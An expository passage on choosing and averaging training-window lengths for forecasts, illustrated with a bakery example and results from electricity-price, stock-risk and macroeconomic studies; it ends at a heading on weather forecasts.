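A forecaster who can't tell which window is best can fit the same model on several windows and average the forecasts. In the first example, the bakery's 7-day, 14-day and 30-day means were 121, 116 and 108 loaves, so the average forecast is 115.

### Three windows as one weighted mean

The average of the three means is a weighted mean of the last 30 counts. The latest seven counts are in all three windows, so each has a weight of (1/7 + 1/14 + 1/30)/3. Older counts are in fewer windows, so they get less weight.

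| Age of the count | Windows that contain it | Weight of each day | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 days | 7, 14 and 30 | 0.083 | 58% |
| 8 to 14 days | 14 and 30 | 0.035 | 24% |
| 15 to 30 days | 30 only | 0.011 | 18% |

The estimation variance is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, or 0.058σ², about the same as for a single 17-day window. If the three means had unrelated errors, their average would have a variance of only 0.028σ², but they share their newest data and therefore much of their error.

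After a shift, the average adjusts faster than a 17-day window at first and more slowly at the end. A week after a 3σ shift, its error is 2.66σ², compared with 4.17σ² for the 17-day window. Ten days later, the 17-day window has fully recovered, with an error of 1.06σ², while the average still has an error of 1.25σ². Over the whole recovery, the shift adds 45.7σ² to the average's squared errors and 46.6σ² to those of the 14-day mean. The average also has a lower error than the 14-day mean in stable periods.

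When the level drifts, the average's error is σ²(1 + 0.058 + 5.08q):

| Drift ratio q | N = 7 | N = 14 | N = 30 | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.062 | 1.32σ² | 1.39σ² | 1.68σ² | 1.37σ² |
| 0.015 | 1.19σ² | 1.15σ² | 1.19σ² | 1.14σ² |
| 0.0033 | 1.15σ² | 1.09σ² | 1.07σ² | 1.08σ² |

In each row, the average's error is at most 4% higher than that of the best of the three windows, and the bakery can use the average without knowing q.

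Some of this benefit is guaranteed. On any day, the squared error of an average forecast equals the mean of the individual squared errors minus the variance of the forecasts. In the first example, the bakery sold 117 loaves, and the squared errors were 16, 1 and 81, with a mean of 32.7. The forecasts were 6, 1 and 7 loaves away from their average of 115, which gives a variance of 28.7. The squared error of the average is therefore 4. So averaging never gives a larger squared error than the expected squared error of a window chosen at random, and it helps most when the forecasts differ widely. The best single window can still have a smaller error than the average, as the 14-day mean did here.

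### How averaging trades bias for variance

The theory comes from Pesaran and Pick (2011), in *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows*. They start with a series whose mean shifts once, and compare the forecast from all the data with the average of forecasts from many windows. Forecasts from windows that include data from before the shift are all biased in the same direction, and longer windows are more biased, so the average has less bias than the forecast from all the data. But forecasts from shorter windows are noisier, so averaging also adds variance.

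The table shows the balance for 100 observations with a shift 10 observations ago. The middle column averages the forecasts from all 96 windows of 5 to 100 observations. It combines Pesaran and Pick's exact results with the formulas from earlier sections.

| Size of the shift | All 100 observations | Average over windows | Only the newest 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.010σ² | 1.018σ² | 1.100σ² |
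| 0.2σ | 1.042σ² | 1.037σ² | 1.100σ² |
| 0.4σ | 1.140σ² | 1.097σ² | 1.100σ² |
| 0.75σ | 1.466σ² | 1.296σ² | 1.100σ² |
| 1σ | 1.820σ² | 1.511σ² | 1.100σ² |

If nothing has changed, averaging raises the mean squared error by less than 1% of σ². For shifts between about 0.2σ and 0.4σ, it is more accurate than either using all the data or using only the data since the shift. For larger shifts, it is much more accurate than the first method but much less accurate than the second.

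The last column requires knowing when the shift happened. In 10,000 simulations where the forecaster had to estimate the date, averaging had an error 0.11σ² to 0.16σ² lower than using the estimated date for shifts of up to 0.75σ. For a shift of 1σ, using the estimated date gave better forecasts. Pesaran and Pick also show that if the sample contains many observations from after a break, a window with only those observations is best.

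The number of windows matters little. Averaging over 10 evenly spaced windows reduces the error after a 1σ shift by 0.34σ², compared with 0.31σ² for 96 windows. A simpler version, which Pesaran and Pick credit to Clark and McCracken, averages one rolling and one expanding forecast.

A change in the noise can matter more. Suppose the noise's standard deviation falls to a tenth of its old value and the level barely moves. If the shortest window is five observations, then ten observations after the change, averaging beats using all the data by only 0.01σ², where σ² is the new noise variance. After 20 observations, the advantage is 0.31σ². By then, more of the windows lie entirely within the low-noise period.

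The result about bias can fail when one shift reverses another. On the first day after the rival reopens, the average of the three means is 13.6 loaves too high, compared with 7 for the 30-day mean.

Pesaran and Pick tested averaging on weekly returns of 20 stock-index futures up to November 2008. Averaging forecasts from 10 windows of 15 to 156 weeks gave a typical error 3.2% lower than using only the data since the last estimated break. But the error was only 0.4% lower than with a single 156-week window, and practically the same as with an 85-week window. Weekly returns are almost entirely noise, so a better window could improve the forecasts only slightly.

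### Electricity prices

The most thorough tests of this averaging have used electricity prices. In a day-ahead market, an auction around noon sets 24 prices, one for each hour of the next day. Forecasters usually fit a separate model for each hour, so N is a number of days. Prices spike when spare capacity runs short, can fall below zero when wind and sun are plentiful, and depend on fuel costs and a changing mix of power plants.

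In *A note on averaging day-ahead electricity price forecasts across calibration windows* (2018), Hubicka, Marcjasz and Weron brought the idea to electricity price forecasting, where training windows are called "calibration windows". They found that averaging forecasts over windows of 28 to 728 days did better than selecting one length, and that averaging over a few carefully chosen windows did better still.

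*Selection of Calibration Windows for Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting* (Marcjasz, Serafin and Weron, 2018) extended the test to windows of up to 1,092 days and to three markets (Nord Pool in northern Europe, PJM in the north-eastern United States, and Germany with Austria). They fitted autoregressions both to raw prices and to prices transformed with asinh, a function that compresses large values like a logarithm but also accepts negative ones. Their smaller model has eight or nine coefficients, for recent prices, the day of the week and, in Nord Pool and PJM, forecast demand. The table gives its mean absolute error per megawatt-hour. The mix is a plain average of the forecasts from windows of 56, 84, 112, 714, 721 and 728 days.

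| Market and data | 28 days | 56 days | 364 days | 728 days | 1,092 days | Mix of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nord Pool, raw | 2.95 | 2.60 | 2.47 | 2.41 | 2.33 | 2.32 |
| Nord Pool, asinh | 2.71 | 2.26 | 2.31 | 2.33 | 2.26 | 2.16 |
| PJM, raw | 4.00 | 3.56 | 3.43 | 4.08 | 4.39 | 3.52 |
| PJM, asinh | 68.41 | 3.29 | 3.20 | 3.25 | 3.29 | 3.08 |
| Germany and Austria, raw | 7.07 | 5.92 | 5.57 | 5.63 | 5.71 | 5.48 |
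| Germany and Austria, asinh | 6.62 | 5.60 | 5.35 | 5.38 | 5.46 | 5.26 |

The best single window length depends on the market and on whether the prices are transformed. With raw prices, it is three years for Nord Pool and one year for the other two markets. With transformed prices, eight weeks and three years are practically tied for Nord Pool. In PJM, a three-year window of raw prices gives an error 28% higher than a one-year window. Marcjasz and colleagues suggest that this is because the longer windows contain price spikes from an earlier, more volatile period. The transformation shrinks those spikes, and the difference falls to 3%.

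The mix beats all five single windows in every row except raw PJM prices, where the one-year window does better. For those prices, a version of the mix that gives less weight to poorly performing windows has an error of 3.38, lower than the one-year window's.

A 28-day window did worst in every row except raw PJM prices, and for transformed PJM prices its average error was $68. With a larger model of up to 14 coefficients, that error was infinite. Twenty-eight days give such a model as few as two observations per coefficient, and at that ratio estimation alone roughly doubles the expected squared error. Converting the forecasts back to prices probably then magnified the worst ones, because the inverse transformation grows exponentially. A transformed forecast of 10 becomes a price about 11,000 times the scale unit.

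Averaging doesn't protect against a very large error from one window. When the average used short windows of 28, 56 and 84 days instead of 56, 84 and 112, its error for transformed PJM prices rose from 3.08 to 13.80. The same change slightly reduced the error in Nord Pool. Because a 28-day window can seem harmless for years in one market but greatly increase the average's error in another, Marcjasz and colleagues recommend a shortest window of 56 days.

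In five of the six rows, the mix of six also had a lower error than the average over all 673 windows from 56 to 728 days. Most of those windows are long and overlap heavily. If the model were a plain mean, the latest 56 days would get 21% of the weight in the average over all windows and 40% in the mix of six. The mix is much faster to compute.

Forecasters still have to choose the six windows, and comparing many combinations on the same data favours those that do well by chance. Uniejewski and Maciejowska (2022) automate this choice in *LASSO Principal Component Averaging*. Their method condenses more than 650 forecasts, all from one model with different windows, into a few common components and then selects among them statistically.

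### Averaging through the energy crisis

Serafin and Nitka (2025), in *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting*, tested the same six windows more fairly, using data from after the studies that proposed them. They forecast electricity prices in Germany, Spain and New England from 2021 to 2024. In Germany, the typical error of a 728-day window rose from €28 in 2021 to €51 in 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine. The table shows how much the typical error changed when the six-window average replaced the 728-day window.

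| Market | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | −16.2% | −13.3% | −18.4% | −5.5% |
| Spain | −5.3% | −5.8% | −10.8% | −12.3% |
| New England | −2.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.0% |

Averaging helped in 11 of the 12 cases. The largest gain came in Germany in 2023, when the market was calming down but a two-year window still contained many crisis prices. The exception was New England in 2024. An average over all 673 windows beat the single window there by 2.1%, so the six-window average probably failed to help because three of its six windows were short.

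Averaging also improves forecasts of the whole range of possible prices. In *From electricity prices to profits*, Weron and Maciejowska (2026) averaged forecasts from two short and two long windows for Germany and Spain from 2022 to 2024. They measured accuracy with the continuous ranked probability score, which compares an entire forecast distribution with the outcome. Averaging lowered this error by 5.4% to 10.3%, depending on the market and the method of building the distribution.

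The 10.3% gain comes from a method whose single window had 182 days, while the average included windows of 315 and 322 days, so some of the gain may reflect more data. For the two methods whose longest window was 182 days with or without averaging, the gain was 5.7% to 6.1%. One of the windows had only 42 days of data to estimate 17 coefficients, so even a window too short to rely on by itself can be useful in an average.

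### Choosing past days by resemblance

All training windows select data by age. Serafin and Nitka also tested a method that looks for past days similar to the one they want to forecast, however old they are. It has four steps:

1. Describe each of the last 728 days by its circumstances, such as the previous day's prices, the expected demand left after wind and solar power, and the prices of coal, gas and carbon permits.
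2. Measure how far each day's circumstances are from tomorrow's, and fit the regression to the k closest days.
3. For each day in a validation stretch, find the k that would have given the smallest error.
4. Forecast tomorrow's price with each of these values of k, and average the results.

The selected days don't have to be consecutive. The bakery could use this approach after the rival reopens, combining the newest counts with those from before the closure.

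The method beat the single window and both averages over windows in 11 of the 12 cases. The exception was Spain in 2023, where the method's typical error was 1.1% higher than the six-window average's. In Germany, its error was 2.2% to 5.2% lower than the six-window average's. In New England, it was 10.5% lower in 2023 and 13.0% lower in 2024, when the six-window average did badly.

Serafin and Nitka conclude that step 4, the averaging, contributes most to this accuracy. Their results suggest that the selection of days also matters. A version that always used the 182 most similar days, with no averaging, beat the six-window average in 10 of the 12 cases. Averaging over k improved on that version in every case, by up to 6%. The full method took 15 minutes to compute four years of New England forecasts, while the 182-day version took 1.3 seconds.

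More accurate forecasts didn't reliably earn more money. Serafin and Nitka simulated a battery that buys power in the hour with the lowest forecast price and sells it later in the hour with the highest. The full resemblance method was the most accurate in 11 cases but never had the highest total profit. Profit depends on ranking the hours correctly, which a forecast can do even with large errors.

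### Averaging against break detection

Nasiadka, Nitka and Weron (2022), in *Calibration window selection based on change-point detection for forecasting electricity prices*, also select data that resemble recent prices, but they select whole periods. Their algorithm looks for up to 12 change points in the last 728 days. It then discards any earlier period whose median price falls outside the middle 95% of prices since the latest change point.

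On German prices, this reduced the typical error from 7.73 with the full 728 days to 7.60, but the difference was not statistically significant. Averaging the forecasts from six ordinary windows gave an error of 7.10, lower than any single window from 56 to 728 days, including the 233-day window that was best in hindsight. Replacing the three long windows in the average with the selected stretches reduced the error only to 7.08.

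Zaborowski and Weron (2025), in *Forecasting electricity prices in the day-ahead market*, compare averaging against a different break-detection algorithm in four European markets, testing on data from 2023 to 2025. For break detection, they fit the model only to data since the last detected break, and try 15 ways of combining forecasts based on breaks in prices, demand and renewable output. For averaging, they use both plain averages and weights from lasso and elastic net, two kinds of regression that penalise large weights.

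They conclude that averaging gives more accurate forecasts and better trading results. Zaborowski reports the same conclusion in a talk abstract for Germany, Finland, Poland and Spain, over a test period that includes the pandemic and the 2022 crisis. The detailed ranking in Zaborowski and Weron's slides is more mixed. On mean absolute error, lasso weights came first and a plain average of a 56-day and a 728-day window came third. On typical error, elastic net came first, a break-detection method second and the single 728-day window third, ahead of every plain average. This may be because short windows are more likely to produce large misses.

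### When one well-chosen window is better

Most of these studies compare averaging with a fixed window that is not tuned to the model or hour. In *Size Matters*, Fezzi and Mosetti (2020) instead found the window with the lowest error in 2015 for each model and each hour of the day, then used it throughout 2016. They tested 10 models with 2 to 64 coefficients, plus a simple benchmark, on prices from Nord Pool and Italy. They compared the best model under this procedure with the best model when every model used a 300-day window.

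Choosing the window first gave lower errors in 39 of the 48 hourly series, and the improvement was statistically significant at the 10% level in 21. The fixed window did better in the other nine, but never significantly. The most surprising result came from a two-coefficient regression that predicts the price from forecast demand alone. With windows of six or seven days, it was the best model in Nord Pool for 13 of the 24 hours, all in the daytime and evening. Its mean absolute error over the whole day was €1.97, compared with €2.09 for the 14-coefficient autoregression.

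For independent data, estimating two coefficients from six days adds about 56% to the expected squared error, so a window that short can outperform a longer one only if the older data are badly out of date. They were for the two-coefficient model, whose average error was about €6.45 with a 300-day window. That model doesn't include past prices, so it can follow a change in the price level only if its window is short. The 14-coefficient model includes yesterday's prices, so its window length matters less, and choosing that length reduced the average error by only about 3%, from €2.15 to €2.09.

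The two-coefficient model was less successful in Italy, where it was best for only two hours of the day. Windows chosen in 2015 also didn't always work well in 2016. For the hour ending at 8 a.m. in Nord Pool, the 14-coefficient model's error was 26% higher with the chosen window than with the fixed 300-day window.

Fezzi and Mosetti found that busy hours favour short windows and simple models, while quiet hours favour long windows and more coefficients. They suggest this is why averaging looked so good in earlier studies, which reported one error for the whole day. A mix of short and long windows suits every hour reasonably well, whereas any single length is wrong for many hours. The windows their procedure chose beat conventional ones, but they didn't test the procedure against averaging. They propose combining window selection with averaging by letting the weights differ between hours.

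A single window is most clearly the better choice after a large change with a known date. Eleven days after the rival shop closed, the average of the bakery's three means has an expected squared error of 50, compared with 22 for a mean of only the 11 days since the closure. An owner who saw the rival close would therefore do better to leave out the older data.

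## Windows that change length with the data

A fixed window is too long just after a shift and too short once the series has settled. An adaptive window is a training window whose length the forecaster resets at each step based on the data. Some methods shorten the window when they detect a change. Others compare windows of different lengths and keep the longest one consistent with recent data.

### Cutting the window after an alarm

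Widmer and Kubat (1996), in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, describe programs that learn rules for classifying examples when the correct rules change over time. The programs keep a window of recent examples still treated as reliable. If the current rules become less accurate or cover too few examples for their length, a heuristic treats this as a sign of change and drops about 20% of the window. Otherwise the window generally grows. At that rate, a 100-day window needs ten cuts to shrink to about 11 days.

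The programs also store old rules and reuse them when earlier conditions return, as when the bakery's rival reopens.

ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", uses a statistical test instead of a heuristic. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, prove limits on how often it raises false alarms and how often it misses changes. After each new observation, it takes three steps:

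1. Split the window into an older and a newer part, at every possible point.
2. Compare the means of the two parts at each split.
3. If any two means differ by more than a threshold, drop the oldest data and check again.

Let n₀ and n₁ be the lengths of the two parts, and let a be the false-alarm rate the forecaster will accept at each check. If the noise is normally distributed with a known variance, a sufficient threshold is

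σ × √(2 ln(2N/a) × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁))

The threshold is higher when either part is short, because the difference between the means is noisier. The logarithm accounts for testing N − 1 splits at once. In the first bakery example, the 30-day window holds 19 old days and 11 new ones. With a = 5%, the threshold at that split is 6.4 loaves. The means differ by 19 loaves, so the bakery drops the old days.

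ADWIN itself assumes only that the data stay within a known range. It estimates the variance from the window and adds a second term to the threshold:

(2/3) × ln(2N/a) × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × (width of the range)

This protection can delay the alarm considerably. Suppose the bakery had 1,000 days of data when the rival closed. The simple threshold would trigger an alarm after two days. If sales can range from 0 to 200 loaves, the second term raises this to about 100 days. ADWIN is better suited to long streams of data than to a few months of daily sales.

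Testing every split of a long window is also slow. A more efficient version, ADWIN2, stores only totals for blocks of data, with larger blocks for older data, and tests only the splits between blocks.

### Why detection takes time

Even an ideal detector needs some data from after the change. Suppose the bakery knows the old level and the possible new one, and only has to decide whether the last s days came from the new level. The best evidence is the mean of those s counts. Its standard error is σ/√s, so the two levels, which differ by Δ, are δ√s standard errors apart.

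To limit false alarms and missed changes to 5% each, the cut-off between the two levels must be 1.645 standard errors from both. That requires δ√s = 3.29, so

s = 10.8/δ²

Halving the shift therefore makes detection take four times as long. The table compares this minimum with the simple ADWIN threshold after 1,000 days at the old level. The last column shows when the average difference first exceeds that threshold.

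| Size of the shift | Fewest days for any test with 5% error rates | Days with the simple ADWIN threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 44 | 94 |
| 1σ | 11 | 22 |
| 3σ | 2 | 3 |
| 4.2σ (the rival's closure) | 1 | 2 |

The ADWIN test takes longer because it doesn't know the levels or the date of the change.

Until the alarm sounds, a long window's mean accumulates nearly Δ² of squared bias a day. The delay is proportional to 1/δ², so the total squared bias before detection is similar for small and large shifts. With the simple ADWIN threshold, it is roughly 20σ² to 30σ² for shifts between 0.5σ and 3σ. An ordinary 30-day window accumulates 2.6σ² while recovering from a 0.5σ shift, 10.5σ² from a 1σ shift and 95σ² from a 3σ shift. Detection is therefore most useful for large shifts. It also lets the bakery use a long window between shifts, which avoids most of the 12σ² a year that estimation variance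 adds to a 30-day window's squared error.

### What a false alarm costs

A false alarm discards good data. Cutting a year of data to 10 days adds a total of about 3σ² in estimation variance over the following year. Missing a 3σ shift for a single day adds 9σ² to the squared error, so for a simple mean it is worth accepting some false alarms to find large shifts sooner. False alarms are more serious for a regression, which needs more data.

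False alarms also tend to happen when the remaining data are misleading. Suppose the bakery knows the old level and tests the last 10 days against it at the 5% level. A false alarm then requires their mean to be at least 0.62σ from the old level, which gives a squared error of at least 0.38σ², compared with an average of 0.10σ² for a 10-day mean.

Outliers can cause larger errors. With a 30-day window and the simple threshold, a single day triggers an alarm if it is 17 loaves from the mean of the other days. The street festival, with 70 extra loaves, would cut the window to one day. The bakery would then forecast 190 loaves for the next day, and the squared error would be about 4,900, seven times the total that the festival adds to the 7-day mean's squared errors. ADWIN's second term prevents this by ensuring that a single observation can't trigger an alarm.

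Correlation between days also causes false alarms. If half of each deviation carries over to the next day, the mean of a long stretch has about 1.7 times the standard error used to set the threshold. Finally, the bakery repeats the test every day, and an ordinary 5% test on fresh data each day would produce about 18 false alarms a year.

### Keeping the longest window that passes

In *A stability principle for learning under nonstationarity* (2025), Huang and Wang propose preferring the longer window unless it is significantly worse on recent data. The forecaster tests each candidate window against every shorter one:

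1. Fit the model on both windows.
2. Measure how well each fit matches the data in the shorter window.
3. Reject the longer window if its fit is worse by more than a threshold.

The forecaster then uses the longest window that passes all its tests. If the model is a mean and the loss is squared error, the difference in step 3 is the squared difference between the two means.

Huang and Wang set the threshold with a formula whose constants the forecaster must choose. Li, Lyu and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting*, calculate it from the data with the bootstrap, a method that measures chance variation by resampling. They call their approach bootstrap-based adaptive window selection (BAWS). For a shorter window of i observations, they draw i values from it at random, with repeats allowed, and refit the model. They then measure how much worse the refitted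 model fits the actual window than the original model does. After repeating this 500 times or more, they set the threshold at a high percentile of the differences, usually the 90th. For correlated data, they resample blocks of consecutive observations.

In the bakery's first example, the 7-day mean is 121, and its bootstrap threshold is about 6.5. The 14-day window fails because its mean is 116, which gives a squared difference of 25. The 30-day window also fails, with a squared difference of 169. An 11-day window, with a mean of about 120, would pass.

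Li and colleagues illustrate the rule with 500 observations whose mean shifts by Δ after the first 250. The candidate windows are the latest 250 observations and all 500. The mean of all 500 is halfway between the means of the two halves, so its squared difference from the mean of the latest 250 is close to Δ²/4. The threshold is about 2.7σ²/250, so the rule tends to reject the longer window when the shift is larger than about 0.21σ. Dropping the older half reduces the expected error for shifts above 0.09σ, but the benefit is tiny between 0.09σ and 0.21σ. If the mean has not changed, the rule wrongly rejects the longer window about 2% of the time.

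The detection delay has the same form as before. With s observations since the change and a much longer candidate window, the squared difference is close to Δ² and the threshold is about 2.7σ²/s. The squared difference therefore exceeds the threshold after about 2.7/δ² observations, or 11 days for a 0.5σ shift. This is sooner than the 44 days in the table because the error rates are higher. A single comparison has a false-alarm rate of about 10%, and at 11 days the rule still misses the shift about half the time.

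The full procedure makes many overlapping comparisons, so its overall false-alarm rate is unknown. Li and colleagues mention a correction that limits this rate, but they consider it too conservative and don't use it in their tests.

### Results with simulated shifts

In the simplest simulation, the mean rises by 2σ halfway through 2,000 observations. Forecasting starts at observation 501. The table shows the total squared error beyond the noise variance, averaged over 1,000 runs. The two rows marked with an asterisk come from the formulas in earlier sections.

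| Method | Total squared error beyond noise |
|---|---|
| All the data | 501.9 |
| Fixed window of 750 | 251.8 |
| Fixed window of 250 | 85.6 |
| Best fixed window, 34 observations* | 22.9 |
| BAWS, 90th percentile | 17.9 |
| Huang and Wang's method | 14.8 |
| All data since the shift, date known* | 3.0 |

The fixed windows in this study had at least 250 observations, which makes the adaptive methods look better than they would against a well-chosen fixed window. The recovery formula gives 85.3 for the 250-observation window, which nearly matches the simulated result, so its figure for 34 observations should be reliable. Compared with the 34-observation window, BAWS reduces the avoidable error by 22%, not 79%.

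Li and colleagues also varied the percentile that sets the threshold. They forecast both the mean and the value-at-risk, here the 95% quantile. They scored the quantile forecasts with a loss function designed for quantiles, and the table shows how much the loss exceeds that of the true quantile.

| Percentile | Average window, mean | Error, mean | Average window, quantile | Error, quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
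| 80th | 263 | 24.9 | 442 | 4.74 |
| 90th | 390 | 17.9 | 573 | 5.04 |
| 99th | 547 | 11.9 | 732 | 7.33 |

A window that always reached back to the last shift would have averaged about 583 observations. For the mean, the shift is easy to detect, so most of the avoidable error comes from false alarms and the highest threshold works best. At the 90th percentile, the average window is a third shorter than it could be. The shift is harder to detect in the quantile than in the mean. At the 99th percentile, the average window is longer than 583, so it must often include data from before the shift, and a lower threshold works better. The best threshold therefore depends on what the forecaster is predicting.

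The next table shows the quantile error in six simulations, with BAWS at the 90th percentile.

| How the series changes | BAWS | Huang and Wang | Fixed 250 | All the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shift in the mean | 5.0 | 20.4 | 7.8 | 35.4 |
| Two shifts in the mean | 12.0 | 31.5 | 26.3 | 72.6 |
| Two shifts in mean and variance | 7.4 | 9.6 | 11.2 | 59.8 |
| Slow wave | 5.0 | 52.8 | 10.2 | 57.8 |
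| Random walk | 5.4 | 24.9 | 4.9 | 26.1 |
| Random walk with growth | 3.2 | 9.3 | 2.7 | 9.5 |

BAWS did best when the changes were sudden or followed a wave, while the 250-observation window did slightly better on both random walks. This fits the earlier finding that adapting the window can help little when the level drifts at random. The variances Li and colleagues report suggest that every run used the same random-walk path, so the two random-walk results are weaker evidence than 1,000 runs would normally provide.

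The large errors of Huang and Wang's method are probably due more to its constants than to its stability rule. The constants, taken from their original paper, allowed windows that were far too long for quantiles. When forecasting the mean, the method beat BAWS after both one and two shifts. But when the variance also changed, its error was 297.8, compared with 64.2 for BAWS. A threshold that doesn't rise with the noise will reject good windows when the noise increases.

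### Results for stock-market risk

Li and colleagues then jointly forecast the daily value-at-risk and expected shortfall of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, from the end of 2006 to October 2025. Expected shortfall is the average loss on days when losses exceed the value-at-risk. Lower scores mean better forecasts.

| Period | BAWS | Huang and Wang | 250 days | 500 days | 750 days | All the data |
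|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole period | 2.264 | 2.315 | 2.357 | 2.412 | 2.417 | 2.445 |
| 2008 financial crisis | 3.251 | 3.185 | 3.663 | 3.832 | 4.041 | 4.178 |
| Covid-19 | 4.050 | 3.875 | 4.175 | 4.106 | 4.222 | 4.141 |
| 2025 US tariffs | 2.312 | 2.386 | 2.389 | 2.404 | 2.302 | 2.329 |

BAWS had the best score over the whole period. Huang and Wang's method, with a much smaller constant than in the simulations, did better during the financial crisis and the pandemic. Li and colleagues note that the risk forecasts from Huang and Wang's method rose sharply after extreme losses, which they interpret as overreaction. In the tariff episode, the 750-day window was slightly better than BAWS.

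Shorter fixed windows scored better than longer ones, both over the whole period and in the financial crisis, but the study didn't test any below 250 days. A shorter fixed window may therefore provide some of the improvement, although very short windows contain too few large losses to estimate these measures well.

### Choosing the model and the window together

The best window also depends on the model. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, which Huang and Wang wrote with three colleagues, proves an upper limit on forecast error with three parts:

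- **Misspecification** is the error that remains because even the best version of the model can't match the true relationship. A richer model reduces it.
- **Statistical uncertainty** corresponds to estimation variance, which is larger for richer models and shorter windows.
- **Non-stationarity** is the largest difference between current conditions and those at any time in the window. It can only increase as the window gets longer.

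*The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* gives an example in which the true relationship is a straight line plus a small wave of height γ, and the line's slope changes by η each period. Ignoring constants, a linear model fitted on N observations has an error bound of γ² + 1/N + Nη, so its best window is η^(−1/2). A flexible model can fit the wave, but its statistical uncertainty falls more slowly, as N^(−2/3), so its best window is η^(−3/5).

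With η = 0.0001, the best windows are about 100 observations for the linear model and 250 for the flexible one. The flexible model has the lower error limit only if γ is above roughly 0.16. Faster drift raises this threshold because the flexible model then relies on more outdated data. These window lengths are only illustrative, since the error limit is a worst case. For a steady trend, the exact formula for a mean gives a best window that grows faster as the trend slows.

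The study's selection method, ATOMS, chooses among already fitted models. The candidates are random forests (averages of many decision trees) and three kinds of penalised linear regression, each with several settings. The training windows contain 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 months, or all the data. Each month, the forecaster uses 80% of trading days for fitting and the other 20% for validation.

ATOMS compares two candidates by the average difference between their squared errors on the validation days. For each pair, it chooses how many months of validation data to use. An average over a few months is noisy, while one over many months may include outdated conditions. ATOMS estimates this staleness by checking how far the average over a long period differs from the averages over shorter ones, after allowing for noise. It then picks the period with the lowest sum of estimated noise and staleness. This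 resembles the stability rule, but applies to the validation period instead of the training window.

ATOMS uses a tournament to keep the number of comparisons manageable. In each round, it picks one candidate at random and compares it with all the others. The candidates that beat it go on to the next round, and if none do, the one picked wins.

The study tested ATOMS on the returns of 17 US industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016, using 129 predictors. R² is the proportional reduction in squared error from using a method instead of always forecasting zero.

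| Method | Whole period | 1990 recession | 2001 recession | 2008 crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMS | 0.049 | 0.027 | 0.125 | 0.041 |
| Last 32 months for validation | 0.022 | 0.009 | 0.096 | −0.001 |
| Last 128 months | 0.041 | −0.031 | 0.123 | 0.035 |
| All past months | 0.043 | −0.031 | 0.117 | 0.039 |
| Cross-validation on 36 months | 0.035 | −0.009 | 0.071 | 0.014 |

The study reports a 14% gain over the best fixed validation stretch, based on R² rising from 0.043 to 0.049. Squared error falls by only 0.6%. All the methods in the table can choose among different models and training windows, so the comparison measures the benefit of adapting the validation stretch, not the benefit of choosing the model and training window together.

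The largest gain came in the 1990 recession, but that period covers only five months. The short validation stretch did worst in the 2008 crisis, possibly because crisis data are noisy and older data include earlier crises. Using only recent data is therefore not always best after conditions change.

Small gains in accuracy can matter to investors. A portfolio based on the ATOMS forecasts had a monthly Sharpe ratio (average return divided by the standard deviation of returns) of 0.33, compared with 0.30 for the best alternative. But this calculation assumes trading costs below 0.0002% of the amount traded, so real investors would keep less of this gain.

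### Methods that need no detection

Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*, ask whether forecasters should look for breaks at all. Their monitoring method adds up the forecast errors, scaled so that each has the same expected size when nothing changes. These errors roughly cancel out in a stable series, but after a shift they tend to have the same sign. The method signals a break when the total crosses a limit that accounts for repeated testing.

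After an alarm, the forecaster waits five periods to collect new data. The forecast then moves gradually from a model fitted on all the data to one fitted only on data since the alarm. In the simulations, this transition takes 20 or 60 periods.

Eklund and colleagues compare monitoring against rolling windows, averaging over all window lengths, and exponential smoothing. In one simulation, the series' level shifts at observation 110, and they evaluate the forecasts from observation 100 to 150. The table shows the typical error relative to that of forecasts using all the data.

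| Method | No shift | Shift of 0.8 | Shift of 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, 20-period transition | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Rolling window of 20 | 1.09 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Rolling window of 60 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Average over windows | 1.01 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Exponential smoothing, α = 0.05 | 1.04 | 0.87 | 0.63 |

Monitoring did no harm when nothing changed, but it helped much less than the other methods after a shift, partly because the transition was slow. With the 60-period version, the test ends before the forecasts rely fully on new data, and the error after the largest shift is 0.91. A faster response to the alarm might have worked better.

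They also forecast 94 UK and 97 US quarterly economic series with simple autoregressions. The table gives the average relative error.

| Series and period | Monitoring | Rolling window of 40 | Average over windows | Exponential smoothing, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 1992–1999 | 0.978 | 0.957 | 0.918 | 0.925 |
| UK, 2000–2008 | 0.972 | 0.925 | 0.903 | 0.914 |
| US, 1975–1986 | 1.011 | 1.033 | 1.032 | 1.043 |
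| US, 1986–1997 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| US, 1998–2008 | 0.998 | 1.002 | 0.952 | 0.984 |

Averaging over windows had the lowest error, or tied for it, in four of the five periods. In the fifth, the US from 1975 to 1986, using all the data was best, and of the other methods, monitoring added the least error. A standard test on the full sample found breaks in 33 of the UK series but only six of the US ones, which may explain why all the methods helped more in the UK.

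Monitoring usually avoided large losses. In the first UK period, its error for any series was at most 5% higher than with all the data, while the rolling window's was up to 53% higher. But monitoring's error for one US series in the last period was 62% higher. Eklund and colleagues conclude that the average gains from monitoring are too small to recommend it, and the electricity-price studies also found that averaging generally did better than break detection.

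Adaptive windows can also perform worse than retraining on all the data. In *Combining Similarity in Time and Space for Training Set Formation*, Žliobaitė tested two window-based methods on six classification problems where gradual change seemed likely. Using all past data ranked above both methods with three of the four types of classifier. The windows helped most on electricity data, where the changes were more sudden.

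## Window length in weather, epidemic and inflation forecasts

Data go out of date for different reasons in different fields. Weather models' errors vary with the seasons, so data from last April can help with this April. In a new epidemic, the rate of spread can change within days, and earlier conditions may never return. Inflation usually changes slowly, but each year adds only 12 monthly figures.

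### Correcting weather forecasts

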